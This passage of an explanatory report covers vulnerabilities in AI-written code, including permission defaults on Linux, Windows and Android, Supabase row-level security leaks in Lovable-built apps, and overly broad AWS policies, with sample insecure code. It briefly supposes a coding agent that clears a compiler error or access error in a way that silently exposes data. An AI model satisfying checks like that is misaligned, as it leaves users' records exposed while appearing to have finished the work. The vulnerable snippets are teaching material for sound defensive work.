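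The most serious warnings were about exposed passwords and keys. Sakib and colleagues judged 74 of these to be genuine exposures, and humans had added 67.6% of them. That fits Kraishan's finding, but the share is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the code in these files humans wrote.

Neither result extends to missing permission checks like the one on the invoice 17 page, which leave no risky pattern to find.

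### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI

*Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker run by Georgia Tech's security lab SSLab, counted 78 published vulnerabilities that AI-written code had introduced between May 1, 2025 and March 24, 2026. It rated 43 of them Critical or High. One was in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, where a plugin meant to admit only users on a list admitted everyone if the list was empty.

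Vibe Security Radar finds such cases by tracing the lines changed in a vulnerability's fix back to the commit that introduced them. It then checks that commit for an AI tool's signature, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, and uses a language model to assess whether the commit caused the flaw.

The count of 78 cases is a minimum because the tracker misses AI code without a signature, closed-source software, and flaws with no public fix. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories it scanned had a fix to trace. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of that group, but the share of vulnerabilities caused by AI is unknown because nobody knows how much of the remaining code was unsigned AI work. The count also can't be used to rank the tools by security, since popular tools that sign their commits are more likely to appear in it. Eight of the ten most recent entries involved Claude Code, which is popular and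 signs its commits.

InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that monthly totals rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The totals could rise because there is more AI-written code, even if that code is getting safer. A few heavily examined projects can also raise the total, and five of those ten recent entries were in OpenClaw.

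### Why the rates differ

Each figure answers a narrower question than the one people usually ask.

| Figure | Source | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 25.1% of tasks working and secure | Wu and colleagues | How often does the best of six agents avoid a serious, known flaw when nobody mentions security? |
| 23.8% of tasks correct and secure | Chen and colleagues | How often does an agent avoid a memory error where a human developer made one? |
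| 91.0% or 42.0% of attempts secure | Sun and colleagues | How much does one model's security depend on the code around it? |
| 91.0% of applications vulnerable | Deng and colleagues | How many live, open-source vibe-coded web applications have at least one exploitable flaw? |
| 87% of pull requests flagged | Help Net Security | How often does one company's scanner object to a new feature? |
| 45 findings in nine scripts | Kahn and Hastings | Do three chatbots make similar mistakes in office scripts? |
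| 38.9% of pull requests flagged | Sakib and colleagues | How often do agents' changes to sensitive files contain a risky pattern? |
| Odds ratio of 0.63 | Kraishan | Do agents write easily recognised risky patterns less often than people do? |
| 78 published vulnerabilities | Georgia Tech SSLab | How many known flaws can researchers trace to signed AI code? |

The choice of tasks probably affects the measured failure rate most. A test made only of dangerous situations gives a much higher rate than ordinary work, in which many requests, such as changing a page's colours, offer little chance to create a vulnerability. The best-known figure comes from 2021, when researchers found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot completed. As Deng and colleagues note, the prompts targeted known weaknesses, so the figure was not an estimate for everyday code. Copilot at that time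 suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, and the figure is now only of historical interest.

The method of judging matters too: exploit tests tend to make code look safer than it is, while scanners can err in either direction.

Rates for whole applications are higher than rates for single tasks for a simple mathematical reason. If each of n features has a probability p of containing a vulnerability, and the features are independent, the probability that the application has at least one is:

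1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an application has 20 features and each has a 10% chance of a flaw, the chance of at least one flaw is 88%, assuming flaws are independent. Real flaws are not, since an agent that forgets an ownership check on one page may well forget it on the next, but applications with more features are still more likely to contain a flaw. In the audit of live applications, the smallest (up to 5,000 lines) averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities each and the largest (over 20,000 lines) averaged 12.4. Across all 200 applications, there was about one vulnerability per 2,400 lines of code.

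## How do file and app permissions differ between platforms, and what goes wrong?

The same line of Python can create a private file on Linux and a file that other users can read on Windows, with no error on either system. This can happen because Linux and Windows record permissions differently and start from different defaults.

### Unix mode bits

On Linux and other Unix systems, programmers usually write a file's permissions, or mode, as three digits for its owner, its group and everyone else. Each digit is the sum of 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for running, so in Node.js' *file modes* table a 6 means "read and write" and a 0 means no permission. Mode 640 lets the owner read and change a file, the group only read it, and everyone else do neither. A leading zero, as in 0640, marks the number as octal (base 8).

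When a program tries to open a file, Linux decides as follows:

1. If the program runs as root, the administrator account, it can read and write the file whatever the bits are.
2. If the program's user owns the file, only the first digit applies.
3. If the user does not own the file but belongs to its group, only the second digit applies.
4. For anyone else, the third digit applies.

Linux never combines the digits. With mode 604, members of the file's group cannot read it, although complete strangers can.

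The mode of a new file depends on two numbers. The program requests a mode, and Linux then removes any bits that appear in the umask, a setting for permissions that new files should not have:

final mode = requested mode AND NOT umask

Many programs request mode 0666 when they create a file, and a common umask, 022, reduces that to 0644, which lets every user of the machine read the file. The umask can only remove permissions, so a program that requests 0600 never ends up with a file more open than that.

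A new file on Linux does not normally inherit permissions from its folder, although someone can set up access control lists that new files do inherit. Folder permissions still matter because a user needs permission to pass through every folder on the way to a file, and anyone who can write to a folder can usually delete or replace the files in it.

### Windows access control lists

Each entry in a Windows file's access control list (ACL) allows or denies particular rights to a user or a group. According to Microsoft's *How AccessCheck Works*, Windows reads the entries in order until one of these things happens:

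- An entry denies the user, or one of the user's groups, any of the rights that the program requested. Windows refuses access.
- The entries read so far have together allowed every requested right. Windows grants access.
- The list ends before the entries have allowed every requested right. Windows refuses access.

Suppose the first entry in a Windows file's access control list denies Anna write access, and the second allows all staff to read and write. Anna and Ben are both staff. Ben can write to the file, but Anna can't, because Windows checks the entries in order and refuses her at the first one. If the entries were reversed, Windows would allow Anna's request at the staff entry and never reach the denial.

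Microsoft's *DACLs and ACEs* explains that Windows gives everyone full access to an object that has no discretionary access control list (DACL), but gives nobody access if the DACL exists but is empty. A programmer who removes a file's DACL to clear old permissions therefore opens the file to everyone.

Most programs never write an access control list themselves. According to Microsoft's *1.1.1.9 Inheritance*, an administrator can set default permissions on a folder, and new files in that folder receive them unless the owner sets others. If a program supplies its own permissions when it creates a folder, the new folder inherits nothing from its parent (Microsoft, 2017). Because files inherit permissions when they are created, a file created in a folder open to other users can stay open to them after someone moves it to a private folder (Microsoft, *Moving a file does not recalculate inherited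 permissions*, 2006).

*Windows plays Jenga* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares Linux and Windows, using temporary folders as an example. If a privileged program creates a folder inside `/tmp` on Linux, the folder belongs to that program's account, and ordinary users cannot normally add files to it. On Windows, a folder created inside `C:\Windows\Temp` inherits permissions that let ordinary users add files to it.

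Linux and Windows also treat their most powerful accounts differently. Root can read any file on Linux, but a Windows user can add an entry to a file's permissions that denies access even to SYSTEM, the account Windows uses to run its own services. Kim and colleagues found that 360 Total Security, an antivirus product, could not scan a file with such an entry. The product's maker has since fixed this.

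### A secret file with mode 0600

Suppose the invoicing app needs to save the key for its payment service in a file that only its own account can read. In Python, it might create the file like this:

```python
fd = os.open("payment_key.txt",
             os.O_WRONLY | os.O_CREAT | os.O_EXCL,
             0o600)
```

`O_CREAT` creates the file, and `O_EXCL` makes the call fail if the file already exists. Without `O_EXCL`, the program could write the key into an existing file with looser permissions. The last argument, `0o600`, is Python's way of writing mode 0600.

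On Linux, the owner can read and write the new file, and nobody else except root can open it.

The call also succeeds on Windows. The documentation for Python's *os* module refers readers to the C run-time library, which Python relies on, for the meaning of the mode. Microsoft's *_open, _wopen* page for that library lists only two permissions, reading (0400) and writing (0200), and does not distinguish the owner from anyone else. These add up to 0600, so Windows treats the request as an ordinary one for a file that allows reading and writing.

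The page also states that "all files are readable" in Windows, which means only that the mode cannot remove read access. An ACL can still restrict it, but the program supplied none, so the new file inherits its permissions from the folder. If the program runs in the user's own profile folder, the inherited ACL normally admits only that user, administrators and SYSTEM, so the key is private only because of where the program ran. If it runs in a folder that all users can read, every account on the computer can read the key.

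Changing a file's mode afterwards does not help on Windows, where Python's `os.chmod` can only set or clear the read-only flag and ignores all the other bits. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, has the same limitation. Kim and colleagues looked for a suitable cross-platform way to set file permissions in C, C++, Python, Java, Go and Rust, and found none.

| Python call | Effect on Linux | Effect on Windows |
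|---|---|---|
| `os.open(path, flags, 0o600)`, creating a file | Only the owner can read and write | The file inherits the folder's permissions |
| `os.chmod(path, 0o600)` | Only the owner can read and write | Clears the read-only flag and leaves the ACL alone |
| `os.mkdir(path, 0o700)` | Only the owner can use the folder | Only the current user and administrators can use it, from Python 3.13 |
| `os.mkdir(path, 0o750)` | The owner has full use, and the group can list and open files | No effect on access |

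As the third row shows, an app running Python 3.13 or later can protect the key by creating a folder with mode 0700 and saving the key inside it. Earlier releases may ignore the mode without warning, so a reviewer needs to know both the operating system and the Python version to tell whether the line protects the key. A related function, `os.makedirs`, applies the mode only to the last folder in a path. If the program allows that folder to exist already, the function leaves its permissions unchanged.

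As in the invoice 17 example, the usual functional test passes. To find the flaw, someone has to try opening the file from a second, ordinary Windows account.

### A settings folder that anyone could create

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a permission flaw of its own on Windows. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-35603 Detail*, versions before 2.1.75 loaded system-wide settings from a file in `C:\ProgramData\ClaudeCode` without checking who owned the folder or who could change it. Windows lets ordinary users create folders in ProgramData by default, and Claude Code had not created or restricted its own folder there. An ordinary user could create the folder and add a malicious settings file, which Claude Code would load for anyone who started it on that computer.

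The attack worked only if several people shared the Windows computer and a victim started Claude Code after the malicious file was in place. The flaw therefore posed little risk to developers who didn't share their computers.

OSV's *GHSA-5cwg-9f6j-9jvx* (2026), a second record of the same advisory, lists the flaw's severity as 7.3 out of 10 (High) under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and 5.4 (Medium) under version 4.0. Version 4.0 has a separate field for conditions that must already exist on the victim's system, and the record marks them as present, which probably explains part of the difference. A study that counts "High" vulnerabilities would include this flaw if it used version 3.1 but not if it used version 4.0.

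Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.75. Users with standard automatic updates already had the fix when the advisory came out on April 17, 2026. The advisory classifies the flaw as CWE-426, "Untrusted Search Path", so a count of only the missing-authorization and default-permission categories would exclude it.

Neither record makes clear whether a person or a model wrote the faulty code, so the case shows that this error can reach a widely used product, but not that coding models are prone to it. One possible cause is a habit carried over from Linux, where programs usually keep system-wide settings under `/etc`. Only root can normally create files there, so a program can reasonably assume that an administrator put them in place. That assumption is wrong in ProgramData unless the program first secures its folder. Kim and colleagues report that Microsoft Office 365 does this by setting restrictive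 permissions on its data folder instead of inheriting those of ProgramData.

### Human programmers make these mistakes too

Kim and colleagues analysed 25 Windows products and found 13 vulnerabilities in software from 11 vendors, including Google, Mozilla, Oracle and Samsung. Foxit Reader, a PDF program, let ordinary users write to its add-on folder. Firefox's updater kept a temporary file under ProgramData, in a folder whose inherited permissions were too loose. It later deleted the file with SYSTEM's rights, and an ordinary user could redirect the deletion to a file they had no right to delete. Mozilla has fixed the flaw.

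Kim and colleagues selected programs that run with high privileges and inspected them by hand, so their count of 13 flaws in 25 products does not give a rate for Windows software in general. Many of the flaws involved file links or locks as well as permissions. The researchers did not trace who wrote the code, but people probably wrote most of it, since products such as Firefox and Java are much older than coding agents.

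In the same study, Kim and colleagues asked 21 professional developers, with an average of 10.7 years' experience, to write a logging program that would run with high privileges on both Windows and Linux. The developers had to choose a temporary location, create a folder in it, and write, rename and delete files there. The instructions gave no security guidance. Nineteen of the 21 programs worked, but all 21 were vulnerable.

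In interviews after the task, nine developers correctly described the risk of using temporary folders in privileged programs and explained how to restrict access, but knowing this was not enough. None showed substantial knowledge of the differences between the two file systems, and 18 of the 21 mostly used Linux.

None of the 21 developers wrote a secure program, even though all of them used AI coding assistants such as ChatGPT and Cursor. Kim and colleagues do not separate the assistants' code from the developers' own, so the test does not measure how either would do alone. The wording of the task may also have led participants towards insecure designs, and most of them worked mainly in Python although the task required C or C++. Current models might do better than the ones they used.

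Cases and related measurements like these can show that the errors occur, but not how often models make them. To measure that, researchers would need a controlled test in which they give a coding model the same request for Linux and for Windows, run each program, and try to open its files from a second account.

Kim and colleagues mostly blame Windows. They argue that Microsoft should redesign its file system because even experienced developers struggle to work around it. Docker's security team also called the underlying problem a Windows bug. Microsoft acknowledged the issues but rated them low severity and had no immediate plans to change the design. As the Office folder shows, developers can protect their own applications, but only if they know that the default is unsafe.

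### Android's exported components

An Android app consists of components, such as screens and background services, which the developer lists in a file called the manifest. The `android:exported` attribute controls whether other apps can start a component. The opening screen needs the value `true` because the home screen that launches it is a separate app. A service that only the app's own screens use should have the value `false`.

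Developers could once leave out the `android:exported` attribute, and Android would then export any component that had an intent filter, which describes the kinds of request the component responds to. A developer could add a filter for the app's own use and unknowingly open the component to every other app on the phone. Apps built for Android 12, released in 2021, or later must state a value for every screen, service or message receiver that has a filter.

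Some coding models did not follow the new rule. AppForge (Ran et al.) tested 12 models from 2025 by having each try to write 101 Android apps. Several GPT models and Kimi K2 wrote apps that failed to compile because the declaration was missing. The models could fix this once they saw the error. Feedback on compilation errors of all kinds raised the share of GPT-5's apps that compiled from 45.5% to 82.2%. A coding agent that compiles its own work should therefore seldom deliver an app with this fault.

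The compiler checks only that a value is present, however, and cannot know which value the developer should have chosen. Suppose the invoicing app has an Android version, with a service that copies a customer's invoices to shared storage:

```xml
<service
    android:name=".CopyInvoices"
    android:exported="true">
    <intent-filter>
        <action android:name="com.example.COPY_INVOICES" />
    </intent-filter>
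</service>
```

This manifest satisfies the Android 12 rule, but any app on the phone can start the service unless it has some other protection, and the customer sees nothing unusual. Changing `true` to `false` would close the service to other apps without affecting the invoicing app's own screens. An agent that responds to the compiler error by adding `android:exported="true"` everywhere would clear the error but expose components to other apps without any visible sign.

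AppForge could not detect that mistake. Its tests operate each app through the app's screens and check for the expected results, and a second tool checks whether unexpected inputs crash the app. Neither starts a component from another app, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often models choose the wrong value.

The opposite mistake, giving the opening screen the value `false`, is much easier to notice because the home screen then cannot launch the app. The permissions that an app requests from the phone, such as camera access, follow the same pattern. An app that uses a protected function without the necessary permission can crash, while one that requests more permissions than it needs runs normally. Android's official documentation does not always make clear which permissions are necessary. *Bamboo* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to examine Android's code and identified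 3,100 functions in Android 15 whose online documentation did not state a required permission in the standard form.

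## How do AI-built apps expose other people's records?

In a traditional web app, the visitor's browser sends a request to a server program, which checks who the visitor is and then fetches the data from the database. In many AI-built apps, the browser sends requests directly to a hosted database, so the database's own rules have to keep customers out of each other's records.

Lovable's apps use Supabase more than any other database service. Supabase hosts databases that run on Postgres, an open-source database system. AI agents now create 60% of Supabase's new databases, according to *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026).

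### The public key

By design, the app sends every visitor the key that the browser needs to reach the database, and anyone can find it in the page's code. The key identifies the Supabase project, and a logged-in customer also sends a signed token that identifies them. According to Supabase's *Securing your data*, the key is safe to expose when row-level security (RLS) is on, because the database then checks each row against its access rules and that token.

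Supabase's *Row Level Security* explains that Postgres runs two checks. A grant allows a type of visitor to read or change a table at all, and a row-level security (RLS) rule, called a policy, determines which rows. Until 2026, Supabase's default settings granted full access to every new table in the database's public section, even to visitors who had not logged in. That left RLS as the only barrier, and it was off by default on tables created with SQL commands.

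### Invoice 17 in the database

Suppose an agent builds the invoicing app on Supabase under those old defaults. Maya owns invoice 17 and Tom owns invoice 18. The agent creates the table like this:

```sql
create table invoices (
  id bigint primary key,
  customer_id uuid,
  amount numeric
);
```

These lines set no access rule, so anyone with the public key can read both invoices. The app still looks right because its invoice page requests only the logged-in customer's invoices. But that filter runs in the browser, where the user can change it, and a request without the filter returns the whole table.

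A warning about the missing rule might lead the agent to add this:

```sql
alter table invoices enable row level security;

create policy "Read invoices" on invoices
  for select using (true);
```

RLS is now on and the table has a policy, but the policy's condition is true for every row. Maya and Tom can each still read both invoices. A correct policy compares the invoice's owner with the person asking:

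```sql
drop policy "Read invoices" on invoices;

create policy "Customers read their own invoices" on invoices
  for select to authenticated
  using ((select auth.uid()) = customer_id);
```

`auth.uid()` returns the ID of the logged-in customer. The database in effect adds "where the owner is Maya" to every request Maya makes, whatever query the browser sends. The `drop` line is needed because Postgres returns a row if any ordinary policy allows it. If the agent added the owner policy but left the old one in place, everyone could still read everything.

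| State of the table | Maya can read | Tom can read | A visitor without a login can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLS off | 17 and 18 | 17 and 18 | 17 and 18 |
| RLS on, `using (true)` for everyone | 17 and 18 | 17 and 18 | 17 and 18 |
| RLS on, `using (true)` for logged-in users | 17 and 18 | 17 and 18 | Nothing |
| RLS on, owner policy | 17 | 18 | Nothing |
| RLS on, no policy | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

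The last row is a mistake too, but Maya would notice it at once.

An app can still have permission errors with the owner policy in place. If the agent also lets customers update their own invoices, perhaps to correct an address, Maya can lower the amount on invoice 17, because policies control access by row, not by column. Views (saved queries that an app can read like tables) bypass RLS by default, so a page of monthly totals could expose data that the table's policies protect.

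Supabase recommends testing every table as a logged-out visitor, as the owner and as another user. When a policy hides a row, Postgres leaves it out of the results without reporting an error. A useful test of an invoice table therefore has to confirm both that the owner gets their invoice and that another user does not, since an empty result for the other user could just mean that the table is empty.

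### Lovable and CVE-2025-48757

The best-known case of missing row-level security (RLS) rules began on March 20, 2025, with Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. Matt Palmer, who worked at Lovable's competitor Replit, gives the fullest account in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*. He found that a small change to one of the site's requests returned its whole table of users, with about 500 email addresses. He at first blamed the visible key, then realised that the table had no RLS rules. He says Lovable denied the problem on Twitter, then deleted its posts and took the site down for a time.

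Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script that opened the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase and tested the data requests each page made. It found 303 inadequately protected endpoints (addresses that answer such requests) in 170 (10.3%) of the projects. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys for other services.

The true share of exposed projects could have been higher, because the script never logged in or went beyond the home page. It could also have been lower, because a table that returns all its rows may contain only public listings. The 303 endpoints did not all have the same fault. Three of the six that Palmer prints as examples are functions that return access keys, and RLS policies protect tables rather than functions.

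Palmer emailed Lovable on March 21. The company confirmed receipt three days later but, according to Palmer, never replied again. On April 14 an engineer at Palantir, a data-analysis company, independently posted about the same weakness after extracting home addresses and personal debts from affected sites. That day Palmer gave Lovable 45 days' notice before publishing on May 29.

On April 24, Lovable released version 2.0 with a security scan. Palmer writes that the scan checked only whether a table had a policy, not whether the policy was correct. If so, it would have approved the invoices table with its `using (true)` policy. A month after the release, Palmer retested Linkable, which a Lovable employee maintained. RLS now appeared to work for logged-in users, but a user who was not logged in could read everything and add a record marked "paid" without paying.

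This description, from a competitor's employee, covers the scan as it was in May 2025. Palmer also does not establish that anyone had run the scan on Linkable. Still, the retest shows that a site can expose data even with RLS switched on and a maintainer from the company that built the tool.

NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) describes an insufficient row-level security (RLS) policy in Lovable through April 15, 2025 that let people without a login read from or write to the databases of generated sites. The record is tagged "Disputed", and Lovable objects that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". NIST has not given the flaw its own score, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it at 9.3 out of 10, or Critical.

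A single severity score fits this case badly because the faulty rules were in many separate databases with different contents. A 9.3 may be right for an open table of home addresses, but not for one of restaurant menus, which should score zero.

### Exposed databases in 2026

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had the same fault in January 2026. Its founder said publicly that AI had written all the code. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that researchers found the public key within minutes and that no RLS protected the data. They could read 1.5 million tokens that controlled agents' accounts, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained keys to other companies' services. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the fault independently.

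Moltbook needed four rounds of fixes over about three hours. After it blocked read access to its sensitive tables, Wiz could still edit any post. Moltbook blocked that too, but six minutes later Wiz found more open tables, including one with over 29,000 email addresses. Wiz traces the whole exposure to "a single Supabase configuration setting", but that setting, row-level security (RLS), applies to each table separately, so the team had to find and secure each exposed table.

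Several companies have since tried to measure how common such exposures are. *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that UpGuard, a security company, found 16,326 Supabase databases that it could read without credentials, more than half of them with personal data. According to Abbi Labs, which sells a scanner for AI-built apps, UpGuard checked about 300,000 websites that use Supabase and requested a table called "users" from each. That is roughly one exposed database for every 18 sites. UpGuard blames apps written by AI agents, but its sample covered Supabase sites in general, so the total is not evidence that AI-built ones are exposed more often.

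Crissy Field, a security company in Hamburg, looked only at Lovable projects. According to KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026), the company found 34,545 that used Supabase, and 24,664 of those (71%) sent database records to visitors who had not logged in. Some records are meant to be public, such as a shop's products, so the 71% doesn't measure how many projects leaked private data. Email addresses, which appeared in the records of 7,403 projects (21%), are a better sign of a leak, although some could be contact addresses that the owner meant to publish. One forum exposed more than 80,000 user profiles.

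Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) found a critical flaw in 173 of the apps, or 16%. The 98% figure means little, since about half of the reported flaws were low-severity or informational. Symbiotic sells security tools and ran the scan itself.

Other apps had no login at all. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that Red Access, an Israeli security company, found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, and that about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. PPC Land, citing a report in *WIRED* on the same research, says that more than 5,000 apps had essentially no security and that close to 2,000 of those appeared to expose private data. The lower figure of close to 2,000 is safer to quote.

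The Supabase surveys by UpGuard and Crissy Field tested only what someone without a login could read, so they would have missed an invoices table that lets any logged-in customer read every invoice. Finding that error requires two accounts on each app, which is hard to arrange for thousands of sites without their owners' consent. The error is a form of broken access control, the largest group of flaws in the audit by Deng and colleagues.

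Human programmers made the same mistake before vibe coding was common. Willison (2024) describes a scan of apps built on Firebase, a Google service that also lets apps talk directly to the database. The scan found about 125 million unprotected records in 900 apps, including 20 million passwords. This design was already risky, and coding agents let many more people use it.

### A wrong rule behind working controls

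Sygnia, which investigates security incidents, found a different kind of exposure in an app that a financial firm used to sign up new customers. The Next Web's *The AI wrote every security control. It skipped the question underneath* reports that the firm built the app largely with Claude and that the app stored identity documents, payment details and Social Security numbers.

Applicants often stop halfway and come back later, before they have an account or a password. Claude had the app give returning applicants temporary access tokens. The tokens expired, and the app limited how often people could request them, logged their use, and monitored for suspicious activity. But the app issued a token to anyone who supplied an applicant's identifier, a long code that labeled the record. That token opened the applicant's file, including details of any co-applicants.

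In the invoicing app, the equivalent would be a page that asks for the invoice number and then issues a pass to see the invoice. The pass expires and a log records who used it, but neither measure stops the wrong person from getting a pass.

The code contained an access rule and followed it correctly, but the rule treated anyone who knew an identifier as the applicant. Switching on a default setting would not have fixed this, and a static scanner would have found no insecure pattern. Sygnia discovered the flaw by having a language model review the code.

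An identifier of this kind is much harder to guess than "17", so an attacker would first have to get one, for example from a shared link or a log file. That lowers the risk but does not remove it, because systems do not normally treat identifiers as secrets.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for this case is thin. Sygnia, the vendor that reported it, published the account on the same day it launched an AI security service. It did not name the client, and outsiders cannot check the details.

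### Who is responsible for the default?

Lovable's argument in the CVE dispute has some force, because only the owner of an app knows whether a table is a public price list or a set of private invoices. Supabase (2026) took a similar position in a January review of its security work, writing that it secures the platform, while application-level security "remains the responsibility of each customer". Supabase also warns owners about exposed tables. According to Snap's *Hardening the Data API*, a copy of Supabase's guide, it emails these warnings every day.

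Many owners of vibe-coded apps cannot read an access policy and do not know that their app needs one. Palmer argues that app builders such as Lovable should make the secure configuration the default, and Wiz argues the same about AI assistants that set up Supabase databases. When researchers warned site owners in the Firebase case, only 24% fixed the problem.

Denying access by default also makes mistakes visible, as with Android's opening screen. A forgotten access rule produces an empty page or an error, so the owner asks the agent to fix it. When access is open by default, the app works even without the rule, and the owner may not notice that it is missing.

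Supabase's first step towards closed defaults did not cover most agents. By January 2026, it automatically turned on RLS for tables that people created in its dashboard. Anyone creating tables with SQL commands, as agents commonly do, still had to turn it on themselves or set up a separate automatic rule.

In April, Supabase (2026) went further and announced that the interface browsers use would no longer have access to new tables unless someone explicitly granted it. The change took effect for new projects on May 30 and for existing ones on October 30. Supabase says it made the change partly because agents and scripts now create many tables that nobody reviews, whereas a person reviewed each database change when Supabase launched. Existing tables keep their old access, so the change does not close the databases that UpGuard found.

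The new default could still leave records exposed. When an app requests a table that has no grant, Supabase returns an error with the exact command to grant access, partly so that agents can correct themselves. In Supabase's example, that command lets logged-out visitors read the table. An agent that runs it without also switching on RLS and adding a policy recreates the old problem, much as an agent can satisfy the Android compiler by exporting every component. Supabase tells developers to treat the grant, RLS and the policy as a unit.

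Builders are also responsible for their own platforms, whatever their customers have accepted. In April 2026 a researcher disclosed that Lovable's own platform lacked an ownership check, the same type of flaw as on the invoice 17 page. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that anyone with a free account could reach other users' source code and database credentials. Lovable had fixed the flaw for new projects after a report on March 3, but not for existing ones. According to a narrower account from Halborn, a security company, an accidental change to permissions exposed the chat histories of public projects.

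Lovable first denied a breach and pointed to its settings for public projects. It later admitted that this response had been inadequate and explained that users had misunderstood what "public" covered, Techzine reports.

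## Are AI-written cloud configurations less secure than human-written ones?

The invoicing app keeps a PDF of every invoice in a cloud storage folder. A setting controls whether strangers can open that folder, and coding models now write many such settings. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) found that security scanners raised about 3.5 times as many warnings per cloud resource on AI-written configurations as on human-written ones of similar size. But more than half of Shaw's requests asked for something insecure, and evidence from real projects shows no clear difference between agents and people.

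### From a text file to live resources

With infrastructure as code (IaC), developers write text files describing the servers, databases and storage they want, and a tool creates those resources. The best-known such tool is HashiCorp's Terraform. HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* explains that a Terraform file describes the end result rather than the steps. Terraform compares the file with what already exists, shows a plan of what it will create, change or delete, then applies the plan.

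Terraform has no way to check whether the owner wants a storage folder to be public, so it will create a public one without reporting an error. A carelessly set permission takes effect as soon as Terraform applies the file, whereas a flaw on a rarely used page of an ordinary program may have no effect for months.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) controls access to its cloud with policies, which AWS evaluates each time a user or program makes a request. It refuses the request unless a policy allows it. Suppose the invoicing app has a small program that fetches a PDF when a customer clicks "download". An agent could give that program this policy:

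```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "*",
    "Resource": "*"
  }]
}
```

The asterisks mean every action and every resource. The download program can now delete the customer database, read files that belong to other apps and create new administrator accounts. It needs only this:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
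    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::invoice-pdfs/*"
  }]
}
```

The second policy lets the program read files in the folder `invoice-pdfs` and do nothing else. Customers get their PDFs under either policy, so both pass a functional test. Under either policy, the program still has to check who is requesting an invoice so that customers can't open each other's, but the second limits the damage if an attacker takes over the program.

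AWS publishes an example of an overly broad permission rule as a warning. The description reads "allow access to ec2 instance types and pricing information", but the rule allows every action on every resource.

People also write such policies. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) examined 789 open-source applications on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand. Of these applications, 23.3% had an asterisk in their permitted actions, and seven allowed every action on every resource. Most (88.6%) used one policy for all their programs. In one task-management app, five programs each needed one permission but had the same six, so the program that lists tasks could also delete them. Yeboah-Duako and Datta did not record who wrote the policies, but people probably wrote most of them, since the collection accepted projects from 2014 onwards.

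### GenIaC-SecBench

Human-written configurations also have many faults, so a fault count for AI-written ones means little without a human count from the same scanners. Shaw's benchmark, GenIaC-SecBench, provides one. Its 100 requests, 60 for a single service and 40 for larger systems, cover AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Kubernetes, which runs packaged programs across many machines.

Shaw sent the requests to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and also ran two of them in extra reasoning modes, for a total of 12 model configurations. Each had one attempt per request. The general instructions asked for production-ready code and did not mention security. The models produced 1,196 of the expected 1,200 files because some answers exceeded the maximum length.

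Shaw then ran three scanners, Checkov, Trivy and KICS, on these files and on 634 human-written ones from three public repositories. The scanners gave 38,803 warnings on the AI-written files. Because raw totals are misleading, Shaw divided the warnings on each file by the number of resources the file declares, such as servers, storage folders and network rules. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, had the fewest warnings in total because it wrote hardly any usable resources.

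Even then, warning rates for files of different sizes are not comparable. In the human files, the rate fell from 4.51 warnings per resource in files with one resource to 1.10 in files with 20 or more. One likely reason is that Terraform treats a storage folder's encryption and its block on public access as separate resources, so a bare folder counts as one resource with several warnings, and a well-protected folder as three resources with few. If a model and a person were equally careful, but the model wrote only one-resource files and the person only files with 20 or more, the model's warning rate would be about four times as high.

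Shaw's comparison within size groups gives these ratios:

| Resources in the file | AI warnings per resource, as a multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 to 5 | 2.3 |
| 6 to 10 | 1.8 |
| 11 to 20 | 2.3 |
| 20 or more | 1.4 (not statistically significant) |

Averaged over the size groups, all 12 configurations had 3.21 to 3.87 times the human rate. The ratio exceeds 2.4 only in the first group, the one-resource files, so those files must account for much of that average. Shaw points out that people seldom review such short files carefully, so the gap would be largest in the files that get the least careful review.

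But a counting problem affects the same group. Shaw reports that the software undercounted resources in the AI-written files for Kubernetes and for CloudFormation, AWS's own format. It found an average of about one per file across these 240 files. A file with five resources could therefore end up in the one-resource group with the warnings for all five, which would inflate the 4.9.

The Terraform count is more reliable. AI-written Terraform files averaged 4.60 warnings per resource and human-written ones 2.75, even though the AI files declared ten times as many resources on average, which should have lowered their rate. So there is probably a gap, but 3.5 is a shaky estimate of its size. The models are also older than the current leading ones, which may do better.

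### Extended thinking

Shaw ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same requests in its standard mode, with an added instruction to reason step by step, and with extended thinking, in which the model reasons separately before it answers. On the 60 simple requests, files written with extended thinking had 12.0% fewer warnings per resource than those written with the step-by-step instruction and 13.2% fewer than those written in standard mode. The instruction alone made no measurable difference. Results on the complex requests showed the same pattern, but it could be due to chance because there were only 31 pairs of files.

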